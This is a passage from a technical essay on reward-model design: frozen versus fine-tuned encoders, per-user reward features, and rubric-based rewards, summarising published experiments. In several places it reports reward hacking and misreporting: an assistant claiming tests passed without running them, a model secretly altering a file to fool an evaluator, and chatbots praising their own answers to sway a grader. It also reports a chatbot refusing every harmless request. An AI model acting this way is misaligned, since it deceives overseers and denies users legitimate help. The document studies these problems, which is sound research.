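The computation needed to search deeper limits this remedy. Samuel gave the example of a game with eight possible moves at each turn, where a search ten moves deep would have to evaluate about a billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the result, which under ideal conditions reduces the number to about 66,000. In his checkers program, pruning and good move ordering reduced the effective number of choices per turn to about 2.6. Even at that rate, searching 20 moves deep takes about 14,000 times as much work as searching 10.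 The evaluator must therefore still include any property that affects the game only after the search stops, or the program will miss it.

Search can also improve the evaluator. Samuel trained his evaluator to match the score that a search from the current position produced, and Stockfish's first networks also learned from searched positions. Evaluators trained this way learn to predict some of what a search would find.

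The method depends on knowing the rules, because the program has to generate the positions that follow from each move. The essay scorer in the previous section cannot do this, because an essay has no next moves that would show whether its argument is sound. Information outside the features can therefore correct the score only if someone reads the essay.

Stockfish 18 also corrects its evaluator during the search, adjusting the network's scores according to patterns found so far. Its developers call this correction history, and they say that it and other refinements made the program significantly better at judging fortresses, positions in which the stronger side cannot break through the weaker side's defense. Fortresses are hard to judge by search alone because looking further ahead only reveals more moves that change nothing.

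## Reward models built on a frozen encoder

Chatbot developers usually let training determine a reward model's features, unlike chess programmers, who choose their network's inputs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design as a pretrained language model with a new linear head, both trained on preference pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, fine-tunes all of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights, so the reward model's features aren't fixed.

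Some reward models with "frozen" weights don't have fixed features either. Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix W as it was and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) trains only A and B in this way and describes the base model's weights as frozen. But the encoder computes with W′, so its features change during training.

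Other projects freeze only part of the network, or freeze the encoder only part of the time. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) freezes the lower layers of a small encoder. Those layers act as φ and the layers above them as g, so g is a deep network that can combine features in complicated ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates only the reward model's head while a chatbot trains against it, because updating the whole reward model would take too much compute.

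Two reward model designs use fixed features. In one, developers freeze a pretrained encoder from the start and train a small head on top of it. In the other, they train a set of features on many people's choices, then freeze the features and fit a separate weight vector to each new user.

| Design | What new labels can change | Where two answers can become identical | What else can limit the score |
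|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained with the head | Every weight | In the text the model receives | Too little training data, or misleading data |
| Frozen encoder, small head | The head | In the text or the embedding | A head too simple for the embedding, or too few dimensions for many criteria |
| Shared features, one weight vector per user | That user's weights | In the text or the shared features | A weighted sum over a short list |

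All three designs give each answer a single number, so none can reproduce preferences that form a cycle. But giving each user separate weights removes the disagreement that comes from pooling different people. Training the encoder doesn't prevent misattribution, since Duan and colleagues list length, phrasing and style among the surface cues that reward models often overvalue.

Work on injective transformers showed that a modern language model is unlikely to map two different inputs to exactly the same embedding. In practice, a reward model built on a frozen encoder depends on whether a small head can learn to extract the relevant property from the embedding with the labels available.

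### Frozen and trained encoders compared

Sun and colleagues, who stored embeddings to cut training time to seconds, also measured how this affected performance. They used prompts from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness, and generated ten answers to each. An existing reward model then chose the better answer in each pair, with enough added noise to make between 5% and 45% of the choices wrong. The heads were small neural networks or sets of decision trees, trained on embeddings from Gemma 2B, a model with two billion weights. Sun and colleagues compared them with reward models made by adapting GPT-2 or Gemma 2B itself.

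The heads on frozen embeddings beat the GPT-2 reward models in every condition. They matched the adapted Gemma model on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness, where the adapted model gained more from additional and cleaner labels. When labels were few or noisy, the heads on frozen embeddings did as well as the adapted model or better. A short list of features has the same advantage over a long one when data are scarce.

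These results measure how well each design imitates another reward model, since no person labelled the pairs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can give better results when labels are plentiful and clear, and that cheaper computing may eventually remove the reason for freezing the encoder.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that a linear reward model predicted 66% of the preferences in Anthropic-HH correctly, while a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 predicted 62%. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and a linear head on a stronger encoder's features could beat it even if freezing had no advantage. Separating the effect of freezing from the quality of the encoder requires testing the same encoder both frozen and fine-tuned.

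Li and colleagues made such a comparison with the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which reads images and text. They trained it on 15,000 preference pairs from RLAIF-V, a public dataset labelled by AI, once with only the head trainable and once with the language model trainable too. They also trained a head on 15,000 pairs that needed no judge, each containing a caption from the web and a copy with a planted error, such as a blue fence instead of a red one.

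The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly. The Multimodal RewardBench column covers the five categories that Li and colleagues use to compare heads, and the VL-RewardBench column leaves out test items that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Trainable part | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled | Head | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| AI-labelled | Head and language model | 61.3 | 72.7 |
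| Planted errors | Head | 57.4 | 74.7 |

With the AI-labelled pairs, unfreezing the language model raised scores by five to seven points. On VL-RewardBench, the head trained on planted errors did better than the unfrozen model while using the same frozen features as the weakest entry. Those features could therefore support a much better head than the AI-labelled pairs had produced, so the gain from unfreezing doesn't show that they lacked something the test required. On the other benchmark, the unfrozen model beat both frozen heads, which is consistent with a limit in the features but doesn't establish one.

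Each result comes from a single run, and the frozen and unfrozen models followed different training schedules. The captions were also more than twice as long as the AI-labelled answers, so the third model had more text to learn from.

Low accuracy on a head's own training pairs can also be a sign that its input features limit it. The head in *OR Else* was trained on 8,000 pairs but ranked only 60% to 61% of them correctly. A head that only lacked data would usually fit its training pairs well and fail on new ones. The features, which came from a one-billion-parameter model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, could be the cause, but so could the short training run or inconsistent labels. Training accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

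### Which layer to read

Li and colleagues got the best results from a layer four below the top of the network in the smallest model and twelve below the top in the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters. One likely reason is that a language model's final layers prepare its prediction of the next word, which may make other information harder for a linear head to extract.

Results can differ for reward models that have already learned from preferences. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured the preferred answer's lead at each layer of Skywork-Reward, an open reward model built on Llama 3.1, along the direction used by the final head. On average, this lead reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The earlier layers may still have contained the information, because Nadaf applied one direction to every layer, whereas Li and colleagues trained a new head for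 each.

A linear head on the right layer can compete with a much more expensive judge. The head on the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On another benchmark, MMRB2, the linear head scored 59.9%, while the frozen model itself scored 64.6% when Li and colleagues prompted it to compare the answers and write a verdict. The full network could evidently get more from the input than a weighted sum of one layer's values could.

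### Benchmark accuracy and picking the best answer

Developers often use a reward model for best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Li and colleagues found that a head's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it helped with this task.

In one test, a two-billion-parameter model captioned photographs, and 34.6% of its default captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph. When a head trained on planted errors chose from 16 captions, the rate was 37.6%. Perfect selection from the same captions would have lowered it to 6.6%.

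The head had learned to detect the errors it was trained on. When Li and colleagues added captions with planted errors to the real ones, the head ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. But the 16 real captions differed from one another in many ways at once, and the head could not identify the most truthful one.

They then trained the same kind of head on 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect answers written by the captioning models and labeled by automatic checks. Across four sets of captions, the captions it chose mentioned absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the default captions, but accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The improvement on captions shows that the frozen features carried useful information that the earlier training pairs had not taught the head to use. However, the same check supplied the caption labels and measured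 the result, so the experiment shows that the chosen captions mentioned absent objects less often, not that they were more accurate in general.

Two heads with nearly equal benchmark scores can reward different things. Li and colleagues trained one head on the planted errors that most changed the score of CLIP, an older image-text model, and the other on those that changed it least. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other. On questions about hallucination (mentioning things that aren't in an image), they differed by 6.4 points.

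On the safety and bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the head on the smallest model was right 99.8% of the time, while the head on the eight-billion-parameter model was right only 18.7% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to answer length. Heads on the smaller model tended to score longer answers lower, and heads on the larger model tended to score them higher.

Most of the planted errors left the caption's length unchanged. Pairs of captions with the same length provide no evidence about the weight length should get, so training on them doesn't make the score ignore length. The other comparisons, including those between captions of different images, determine that weight.

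### What CLIP leaves out

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two encoders trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The usual CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is higher when they point in more similar directions. The text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Li and colleagues used CLIP, a widely used encoder, to score 22,000 captions and copies of them with planted errors. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43% of the pairs the error came after the point where CLIP cuts off its input. In those pairs, CLIP received the same input for both captions, so their embeddings were identical and their scores tied. Any head that used only CLIP's embeddings would perform at chance on those pairs, so its accuracy would average 78.5% even if it ranked all the others correctly.

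In the remaining pairs, CLIP's input included the error, but its score often barely changed. The median score fell from 0.303 for the originals to 0.294 for the altered copies, and the score dropped by 0.008 or more in only a quarter of all pairs. A small drop doesn't prove that the embedding omits the error. The CLIP score depends only on how closely the caption's vector aligns with the image's, and a different head might detect the error using other information in the embedding.

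Word order is an older concern. Yuksekgonul and colleagues titled a 2023 paper *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A bag of words is a text with its word order discarded, so an encoder that treated captions purely as bags of words would give "a horse following a dog" and "a dog following a horse" the same embedding. Li and colleagues cite the paper as a precedent for training on captions with swapped words and attributes.

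Newer encoders have removed some of these limits. The linear head on Qwen3-VL ranked about 92% of new pairs correctly on a similar mix of planted errors, although a small share of these used a different image's caption, which is easier to reject. When the copies differed from the originals by a single colour, number, size or position word, a head trained on such pairs still ranked 82% correctly.

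Details inside images were harder to judge. Li and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from an original description and an altered one, then trained heads to prefer the picture that matched the original. On the smallest model, the head was right 94% of the time when the alteration replaced one object with another, such as a pizza with an apple, but only 71% of the time for smaller changes, such as a different colour or number. With the eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 92% and 79%. Some of these errors may come from the generator, which could have drawn the wrong number of objects.

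Training the rest of a vision-language model may not recover such details. When Li and colleagues compared frozen and unfrozen models, they kept the image encoder frozen in both, so any collapse in the encoder would have remained.

### Reward features shared across users

When people want different things, a single reward model has to disappoint some of them even if its features are perfect. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, always choosing the more popular answer leaves 49% with the one they like less. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, address this by giving user h the score

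r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and w_h holds that user's weights. During training, many raters' choices adjust both the shared features φ and a weight vector for each rater. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only w_h changes. Fitting it is a convex problem, as it is for a linear probe.

Barreto and colleagues tested this design on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. This gives 8,192 possible users. The model did not receive the 13 properties and learned its own features from the raters' choices. With 32 learned features and ten choices from each new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of the preferences of 500 new users.

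For comparison, Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model without distinguishing between raters, then refitted its last layer to each new user's ten choices. The refitted model did no better than the unadapted one. They conclude that features learned from pooled choices don't capture how users differ. That is plausible, because if half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, representing length does little to help a model predict the pooled choices. But the last layer of such a model has far more than 32 weights, so ten choices may also have been too few to learn a user's preference, even if the features could represent it.

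The simulation suited the method because each user's preferences were a weighted sum of shared properties. In a harder test, existing public reward models stood in for users, and the shared features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But a new user can only reweight features learned from earlier raters' choices. Someone who cares about a property that none of those raters cared about can express this preference only if the shared features happen to encode that property.

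Recruiting more raters helps fill such gaps. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between a model's error on the training data and its error on new users. With a fixed number of raters, the bound does not fall to zero however many choices each rater makes. For a fixed total number of choices, it is lowest when every choice comes from a separately drawn rater.

### Learning a person's weights from the prompt

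A reward model could infer what a person wants from their earlier choices, supplied in its prompt, instead of fitting new weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple network of this kind can fail for some people even with unlimited examples. The proof assumes that everyone shares the same known features and differs only in the weights, θ.

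For each earlier pair, the network takes the difference between the two answers' features, with the sign set by which answer the person chose. It averages these differences and applies a fixed linear transformation, learned from other people's data, to estimate θ.

Suppose the only feature is a yes-or-no one, and exactly one answer in each pair has it. Under Bradley-Terry, a person with weight θ = 1 chooses that answer 73.1% of the time, so the average is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. Multiplying by 2.164 gives the correct weight of 1. A person with θ = 3 chooses that answer 95.3% of the time, so the average is 0.905. The same multiplier gives a weight of only 1.96, which predicts 87.6%. Because the average can't exceed 1, the network never predicts more than 89.7%, however strong the preference.

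The paper's introduction calls adaptation from such choices impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures", but the proof covers only a network with a single layer of linear attention. In the example, the choices determine the weight, because the logarithm of 0.953/0.047 is about 3. Logistic regression, which Barreto and colleagues use to fit each user's weights, would find it. The network fails because its rule for turning choices into weights is too simple. It predicts the wrong probabilities, but in this example it still ranks every pair correctly.

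Sun, Xu and Wei propose adding the time a person takes to choose, which carries information about how strong the preference is. They prove this lets the network recover the correct weights. A more flexible network might not need the response time.

### What stays fixed when every weight can change

Training all of a reward model's weights still leaves its input format fixed. Barreto and colleagues define the input as a length-limited sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Fine-tuning changes what the network computes from the tokens, but it normally leaves the tokenizer, the program that produces them, unchanged. If a tokenizer converted all text to lowercase, "Polish" and "polish" would be the same input however much the model was trained. A tokenizer that preserves every character avoids this problem, but the network may still have to learn how a word is spelled if it receives the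 word as a single token.

A length limit causes collapse when developers cut long answers short, as the CLIP example shows. Developers can instead leave out long answers, but then their tests don't show how the model handles them. *ResponseRank*, for instance, evaluates its reward models on RewardBench only with pairs in which both answers fit within 1,024 tokens.

Facts that never reach the model are harder to deal with. Suppose two coding assistants both report, "I ran the tests and they all passed", but only one of them ran any tests. A reward model that receives only the report must score both the same. Adding a log of each assistant's commands to its input would let it tell them apart. But if the raters read only the reports, they would approve of both assistants, and training would teach the reward model to ignore the difference in the logs.

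Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study feedback from people who misjudge what a system did. They recall an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. They also describe an experiment in which a language model secretly altered a file, which convinced a simulated evaluator that a checklist was complete.

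In their model, a person assigns a value R to each feature of the system's behaviour. Let λ be the extent to which a feature is really present and ε the extent to which the person believes it is. The true value of the behaviour and the person's feedback are then

value = λ₁R₁ + … + λₖRₖ

feedback = ε₁R₁ + … + εₖRₖ

Suppose grasping the ball is worth 1. If the hand is only in front of the ball but the person giving feedback believes the hand is holding it, the feedback is 1 although the true value is 0. Ordinary training credits that feedback to the position of the hand. If the developers know what the person believed, they can credit the feedback to grasping instead and reward the system only when it grasps the ball.

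This requires a good model of what people believe, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for building one from large pretrained models. Even an exact model can leave the values uncertain. If raters always believe either that the tests ran and passed or that they didn't run, their feedback reveals only the combined value of running the tests and passing them. To tell the two values apart, developers would also need feedback on cases in which raters know that the tests ran and failed.

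## Reward models that score a list of criteria

Some developers build reward models from criteria written in advance, much as chess programmers once wrote features for mobility and king safety. A language model now measures most of the reward model criteria, so they can be as subtle as whether a refusal sounds judgmental.

Lists of criteria are most useful where no program can check an answer, as with medical advice, but they can also supplement an automatic check. For example, a test of the final answer to a maths problem ignores the reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps the test would miss.

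### Scoring each criterion

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward that OpenAI researchers built to teach chatbots when and how to refuse. The researchers split their policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "Response contains a short apology." A language model, the grader, reads the conversation and one proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature. In the researchers' experience, language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy.

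The features' accuracy depends on the grader. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, average accuracy rose from 44% with the smallest grader to 94% with the largest. The researchers also used these answers to tune the grader's instructions, so accuracy on new answers may be lower. Chatbots trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests.

A grader can also give numerical scores. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompt a language model to score each answer on 13 qualities, including factuality, readability and excessive length. In one of their examples, an answer that credited the Mona Lisa to Gian Lorenzo da Sica got the same score for detail as a correct answer, but a much lower score for factuality.

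*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts ratings directly from a language model's embedding, without using answers to questions. The researchers froze an eight-billion-parameter language model and fitted 19 weighted sums of its embedding to ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each sum has a named quality to predict, but can do so well only if that quality is linearly readable from the embedding.

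Gunjal and colleagues use rubrics that usually list different criteria for each prompt, and each criterion gets a yes-or-no verdict. Seven criteria allow only 128 combinations of verdicts, so different answers often tie. Their training method generates 16 answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all 16 get the same verdicts, none has an above-average reward, so the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt, even if the answers differ greatly in ways the rubric leaves out.

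### Turning the scores into one reward

Go and colleagues fit one weight per quality to people's choices, using the Bradley-Terry model with a linear score. Mu and colleagues also fit a linear score, but add it to that of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

total reward = ordinary reward + w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ

To fit the weights, they generated four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair of answers with different ranks, the loss is

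max(0, 1 − (total reward of the better answer − total reward of the worse one))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

A weighted sum can't reward combinations of features, so Mu and colleagues add some combinations to the list. In a simplified version of their rules, an ideal refusal declines, gives no disallowed help and isn't judgmental. A less good refusal differs only in being judgmental, and any answer that gives disallowed help is unacceptable. If the grader assigns probabilities of 0.9 to declining, 0.1 to giving disallowed help and 0.2 to being judgmental, multiplying the relevant probabilities gives 0.648 for ideal, 0.162 for less good and 0.1 for unacceptable. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives feature values of 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. They also use separate lists, of 18 to 23 features, for requests that the chatbot should grant, decline briefly or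 decline with sympathy.

ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt x. A small neural network reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1, so safety can count for more when a question invites a dangerous answer. Because most of the ratings rise with verbosity, the researchers first correct each one:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

They choose λ for each quality so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, but the correction may not suit other data. If the quality and verbosity ratings each have a variance of 1 and their Pearson correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.6, λ is 0.6. On questions where their correlation is only 0.2, the corrected rating has a covariance of −0.4 with verbosity, so it penalises long answers.

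ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its encoder. Most of the improvement came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on easier chat questions fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. For any one prompt, ArmoRM's score is still a weighted sum of the same encoder's features, so those features were already enough to score responses more accurately. But ArmoRM's training also used ratings from eight datasets and preferences from ten, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of named criteria from that of more data.

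Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. One test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. A chatbot trained with these importance labels scored 37.2%, and one trained without them scored 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria mattered more than the labels.

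An advantage of hand-set weights over fitted ones is that they can't absorb the weight of a property missing from the list. If a designer gives length a weight of zero, it stays at zero even when longer answers tend to be better supported and support isn't on the list. The grader can still mistake one property for another, for instance if it tends to judge longer answers more accurate.

A person's choices between answers can show whether any fixed weighting of the criteria fits their preferences. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) starts with all weightings that give every criterion at least 1% of the total, then removes those that contradict the person's choices. No weighting remains for someone who wants answers to hedge only when the evidence is mixed, because some of their choices require a positive weight on hedging and others a negative one. Inconsistent choices can also rule out every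 weighting.

If one answer does at least as well as another on every criterion and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weighting. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* reports errors in 196 of 22,437 such comparisons (0.9%) in the HUMAINE dataset.

### The case for a list

Someone can read a list of criteria, object to an entry and change it. Ratings are harder to correct, because the reward model learns the instructions behind them only from rated examples. When Mu and colleagues first trained a chatbot on human safety ratings, it refused every harmless request in their test. They traced this to the comparison data, which had too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests. In another experiment, some raters favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users outside the US.

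After the researchers fixed the ratings data, they compared three versions of the chatbot. Researchers who knew the policy judged the answers without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
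| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the two percentages and is low if either is low. The rule-based reward had the highest F1 on this test, but only by 1.3 points over helpfulness data alone. Its safety benefit was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real users. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified as safe 85.7% of answers from the helpfulness-only version, 95.2% with the rule-based reward and 98.8% with the human ratings. A developer who cared only about preventing disallowed content would therefore choose the human ratings.

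A reward model that scores a list of criteria also needs little data, because it has few weights to fit. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per type of response were enough, and fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop. When they cut the human safety ratings to 518 answers, the number they had labelled for the grader, the resulting chatbot did slightly worse than the rule-based version on both measures. This comparison is rough because different people had labelled the two sets.

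Go and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on separate samples of the same data and checked whether they agreed about answers that one of them had picked as best. For models that used the 13 qualities as inputs, agreement stabilized at about 500 examples. Ordinary reward models were less consistent, especially with small samples. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since two models whose inputs omit the same property can make the same mistake.

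Their test of over-optimisation is more informative. They treated an existing reward model as the correct judge, trained other reward models on its choices, and used each one to pick the best of up to 256 answers. As the number of answers grew, the score each trained model gave its chosen answer rose faster than the judge's score for that answer. This gap was smaller for the models built on listed qualities, and it began to widen later. Picking from 256 answers is mild optimisation, though, and the version that used GPT-3.5 to score the qualities picked from only 16.

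Go and colleagues also had a language model compare each answer a reward model chose with a random one. On Anthropic-HH, answers chosen by the reward model with listed qualities won 74% of the time and those chosen by an ordinary one won 59%, although both reward models used the same three-billion-parameter language model. On a Reddit dataset, the figures were 58% and 56%, with standard errors of about four points, so there was no clear difference. When GPT-3.5 scored the qualities, the win rates rose to 81% on Anthropic-HH and 67% on Reddit, but each of these figures comes from a single run.

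### How much of human preference a short list captures

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, measured how well a few interpretable features predict which of two answers people choose. For each pair, they computed the difference between the answers' embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers tested whether the descriptions matched the features' values.

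The paper measures prediction with AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across seven datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a fully trained reward model averaged 0.766. The paper reports that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Dividing the two average improvements gives about 65%, and the paper may have averaged over datasets differently.

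About two thirds of the remaining gap between the features and the reward model was probably there before the researchers reduced the embeddings to 32 features. The features achieved 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, which implies an AUC of about 0.70 for the embeddings.

The 67% applies to features learned from each dataset, so a list written in advance could do worse. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness may dominate people's choices there and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. A short list of such features would probably capture less of people's preferences on those questions. An earlier abstract, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets.

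The lists also showed what influenced votes on LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points after accounting for length, and formatting such as headings and bold text raised it by 19. When the researchers relabeled the examples in which voters had preferred harmful answers to refusals, a reward model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss in general performance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim, but compresses preference data into written principles and has a language model apply them to test how well they explain the data.

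A list can also supplement a text encoder instead of replacing it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* adds four features to encoders adapted on Anthropic-HH: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar it is to the prompt. The table gives the results for the best encoder.

| Input | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
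| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 | 83% |

The four separate gains in AUC add up to 0.16, but using the features together raises AUC by only 0.10, so the gains partly overlap. All ten encoders in the study improved, by 0.07 to 0.10.

All these features can be computed from the text, so they may have helped without adding information, as threat inputs can help a chess network. The gain from length is still surprising, because preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The paper suggests that the features work mainly through interactions, and its scoring rule includes products of the features with the text's embedding. Even so, a gain this large from such simple features needs replication.

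### Criteria discovered during training

A list written before training covers the faults its writers expect, but a chatbot can develop others as it learns. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which chatbots trained on rubrics began to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant". The praise often led the grader to judge the advice relevant.

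Gunjal and colleagues tried to anticipate such faults by having a language model write criteria about common mistakes. Removing those criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that the generated criteria lacked the human insight and expertise needed to predict a chatbot's most important failures.

Rezaei and colleagues instead add criteria while the chatbot trains. At each step, for every prompt in the batch:

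1. They sample eight answers from the current chatbot and eight from a comparison model, which is either the chatbot as it was before training or its version from the previous step.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and writes a weighted criterion for each.
3. A further pass removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
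4. The grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and training updates the chatbot.

The table compares fixed rubrics with the version of this method that takes its comparison answers from the previous step. All the rubrics include the same human-written criteria. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers, while GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA results come from separate training on science and maths prompts.

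| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With general criteria for all prompts | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With criteria added during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

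Adding criteria during training gave the best result in every column of the table. It also did better than drawing new criteria from single answers, which supports the researchers' view that language models find useful criteria more easily when they compare answers.

However, the largest gain depends heavily on answer length. Human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly. One likely reason is that a longer answer has more chances to satisfy each criterion. Adding criteria during training raised the win rate by another 8.6 points before the adjustment and 2.4 after it, which put it almost level with the fixed general criteria. The version that compared answers with the untrained chatbot did a little better on the adjusted measure, at 31.5. The gain on GPQA is also modest, at 1.9 points, or about four of its 198 questions.

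Rezaei and colleagues also give a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead one step of training. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, and the rubric includes some of them with the correct weights. For any answer, the rubric's reward then differs from the true reward by at most the combined size of the missing weights. If g is the average direction in which the true reward would change the chatbot, and g′ the direction under the rubric, it follows that

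‖g − g′‖ ≤ S × (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|)

where w₁ to wₘ are the missing weights and S measures how sensitive the chatbot's answer probabilities are to changes in its own weights. Each important criterion added to the rubric lowers the bound. But the bound covers one step, and small errors that all point the same way can add up over thousands of steps. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, full optimisation eventually drives an omitted attribute to its floor, however small its weight.

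The method can find a missing property only if the answers differ in that property and the language model notices the difference. If the current chatbot and the comparison model both praise themselves, comparing their answers won't produce a criterion against self-praise. The untrained chatbot is a safer comparison model because it hasn't picked up habits from training, although using it didn't give better results overall.

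A new criterion can also be wrong. Rezaei and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, for which the rubric gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. They present "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable addition that the rubric does not reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that sentence would train the chatbot to repeat a false claim.

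### What a broad criterion lets in

Many lists include at least one very broad criterion, such as helpfulness in Go and colleagues' list or "Overall Score" in the ratings behind ArmoRM. A capable model applying such a criterion reads the whole answer and can respond to properties that nobody listed, so two answers that tie on every narrow criterion can receive different scores.

Suppose the correct score is a + b, where a is a listed quality and b is an unlisted one. The two are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. A language model also rates overall quality as h = a + b + e, where e is its error, with variance v and no correlation with a or b. The best linear score is

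score = (v/(1 + v))a + (1/(1 + v))h

and its average squared error is v/(1 + v). Without h, the error would be 1. With v = 1, the error is 0.5 and both weights are 0.5, so the broad rating recovers half of the variation that the list missed. A weaker grader with v = 4 recovers only a fifth, and its rating gets a weight of 0.2.

In Go and colleagues' experiments, helpfulness had the largest weight when GPT-3.5 scored the qualities, but it was not among the three largest weights when the smaller Flan-T5 scored them. The formula predicts this if GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness more accurately than Flan-T5 did, though differences in the other scores could also explain it.

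Adding the broad rating means the weights no longer show what the reward model values. In the example with v = 1, the listed quality a has a weight of 0.5, but improving it by one point raises the correct score by 1. The other half of its effect passes through the broad rating h. As the grader becomes more accurate, the weight on a approaches zero and the list adds almost nothing to the broad rating, so someone who asks why an answer scored well learns little more than that the grader considered it good.

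The grader's errors affect the reward in the same way. If self-praise raises h by one point without improving the answer, the reward rises by 0.5. No entry in the list shows this, and replacing the grader could change the reward even if every written criterion stayed the same.

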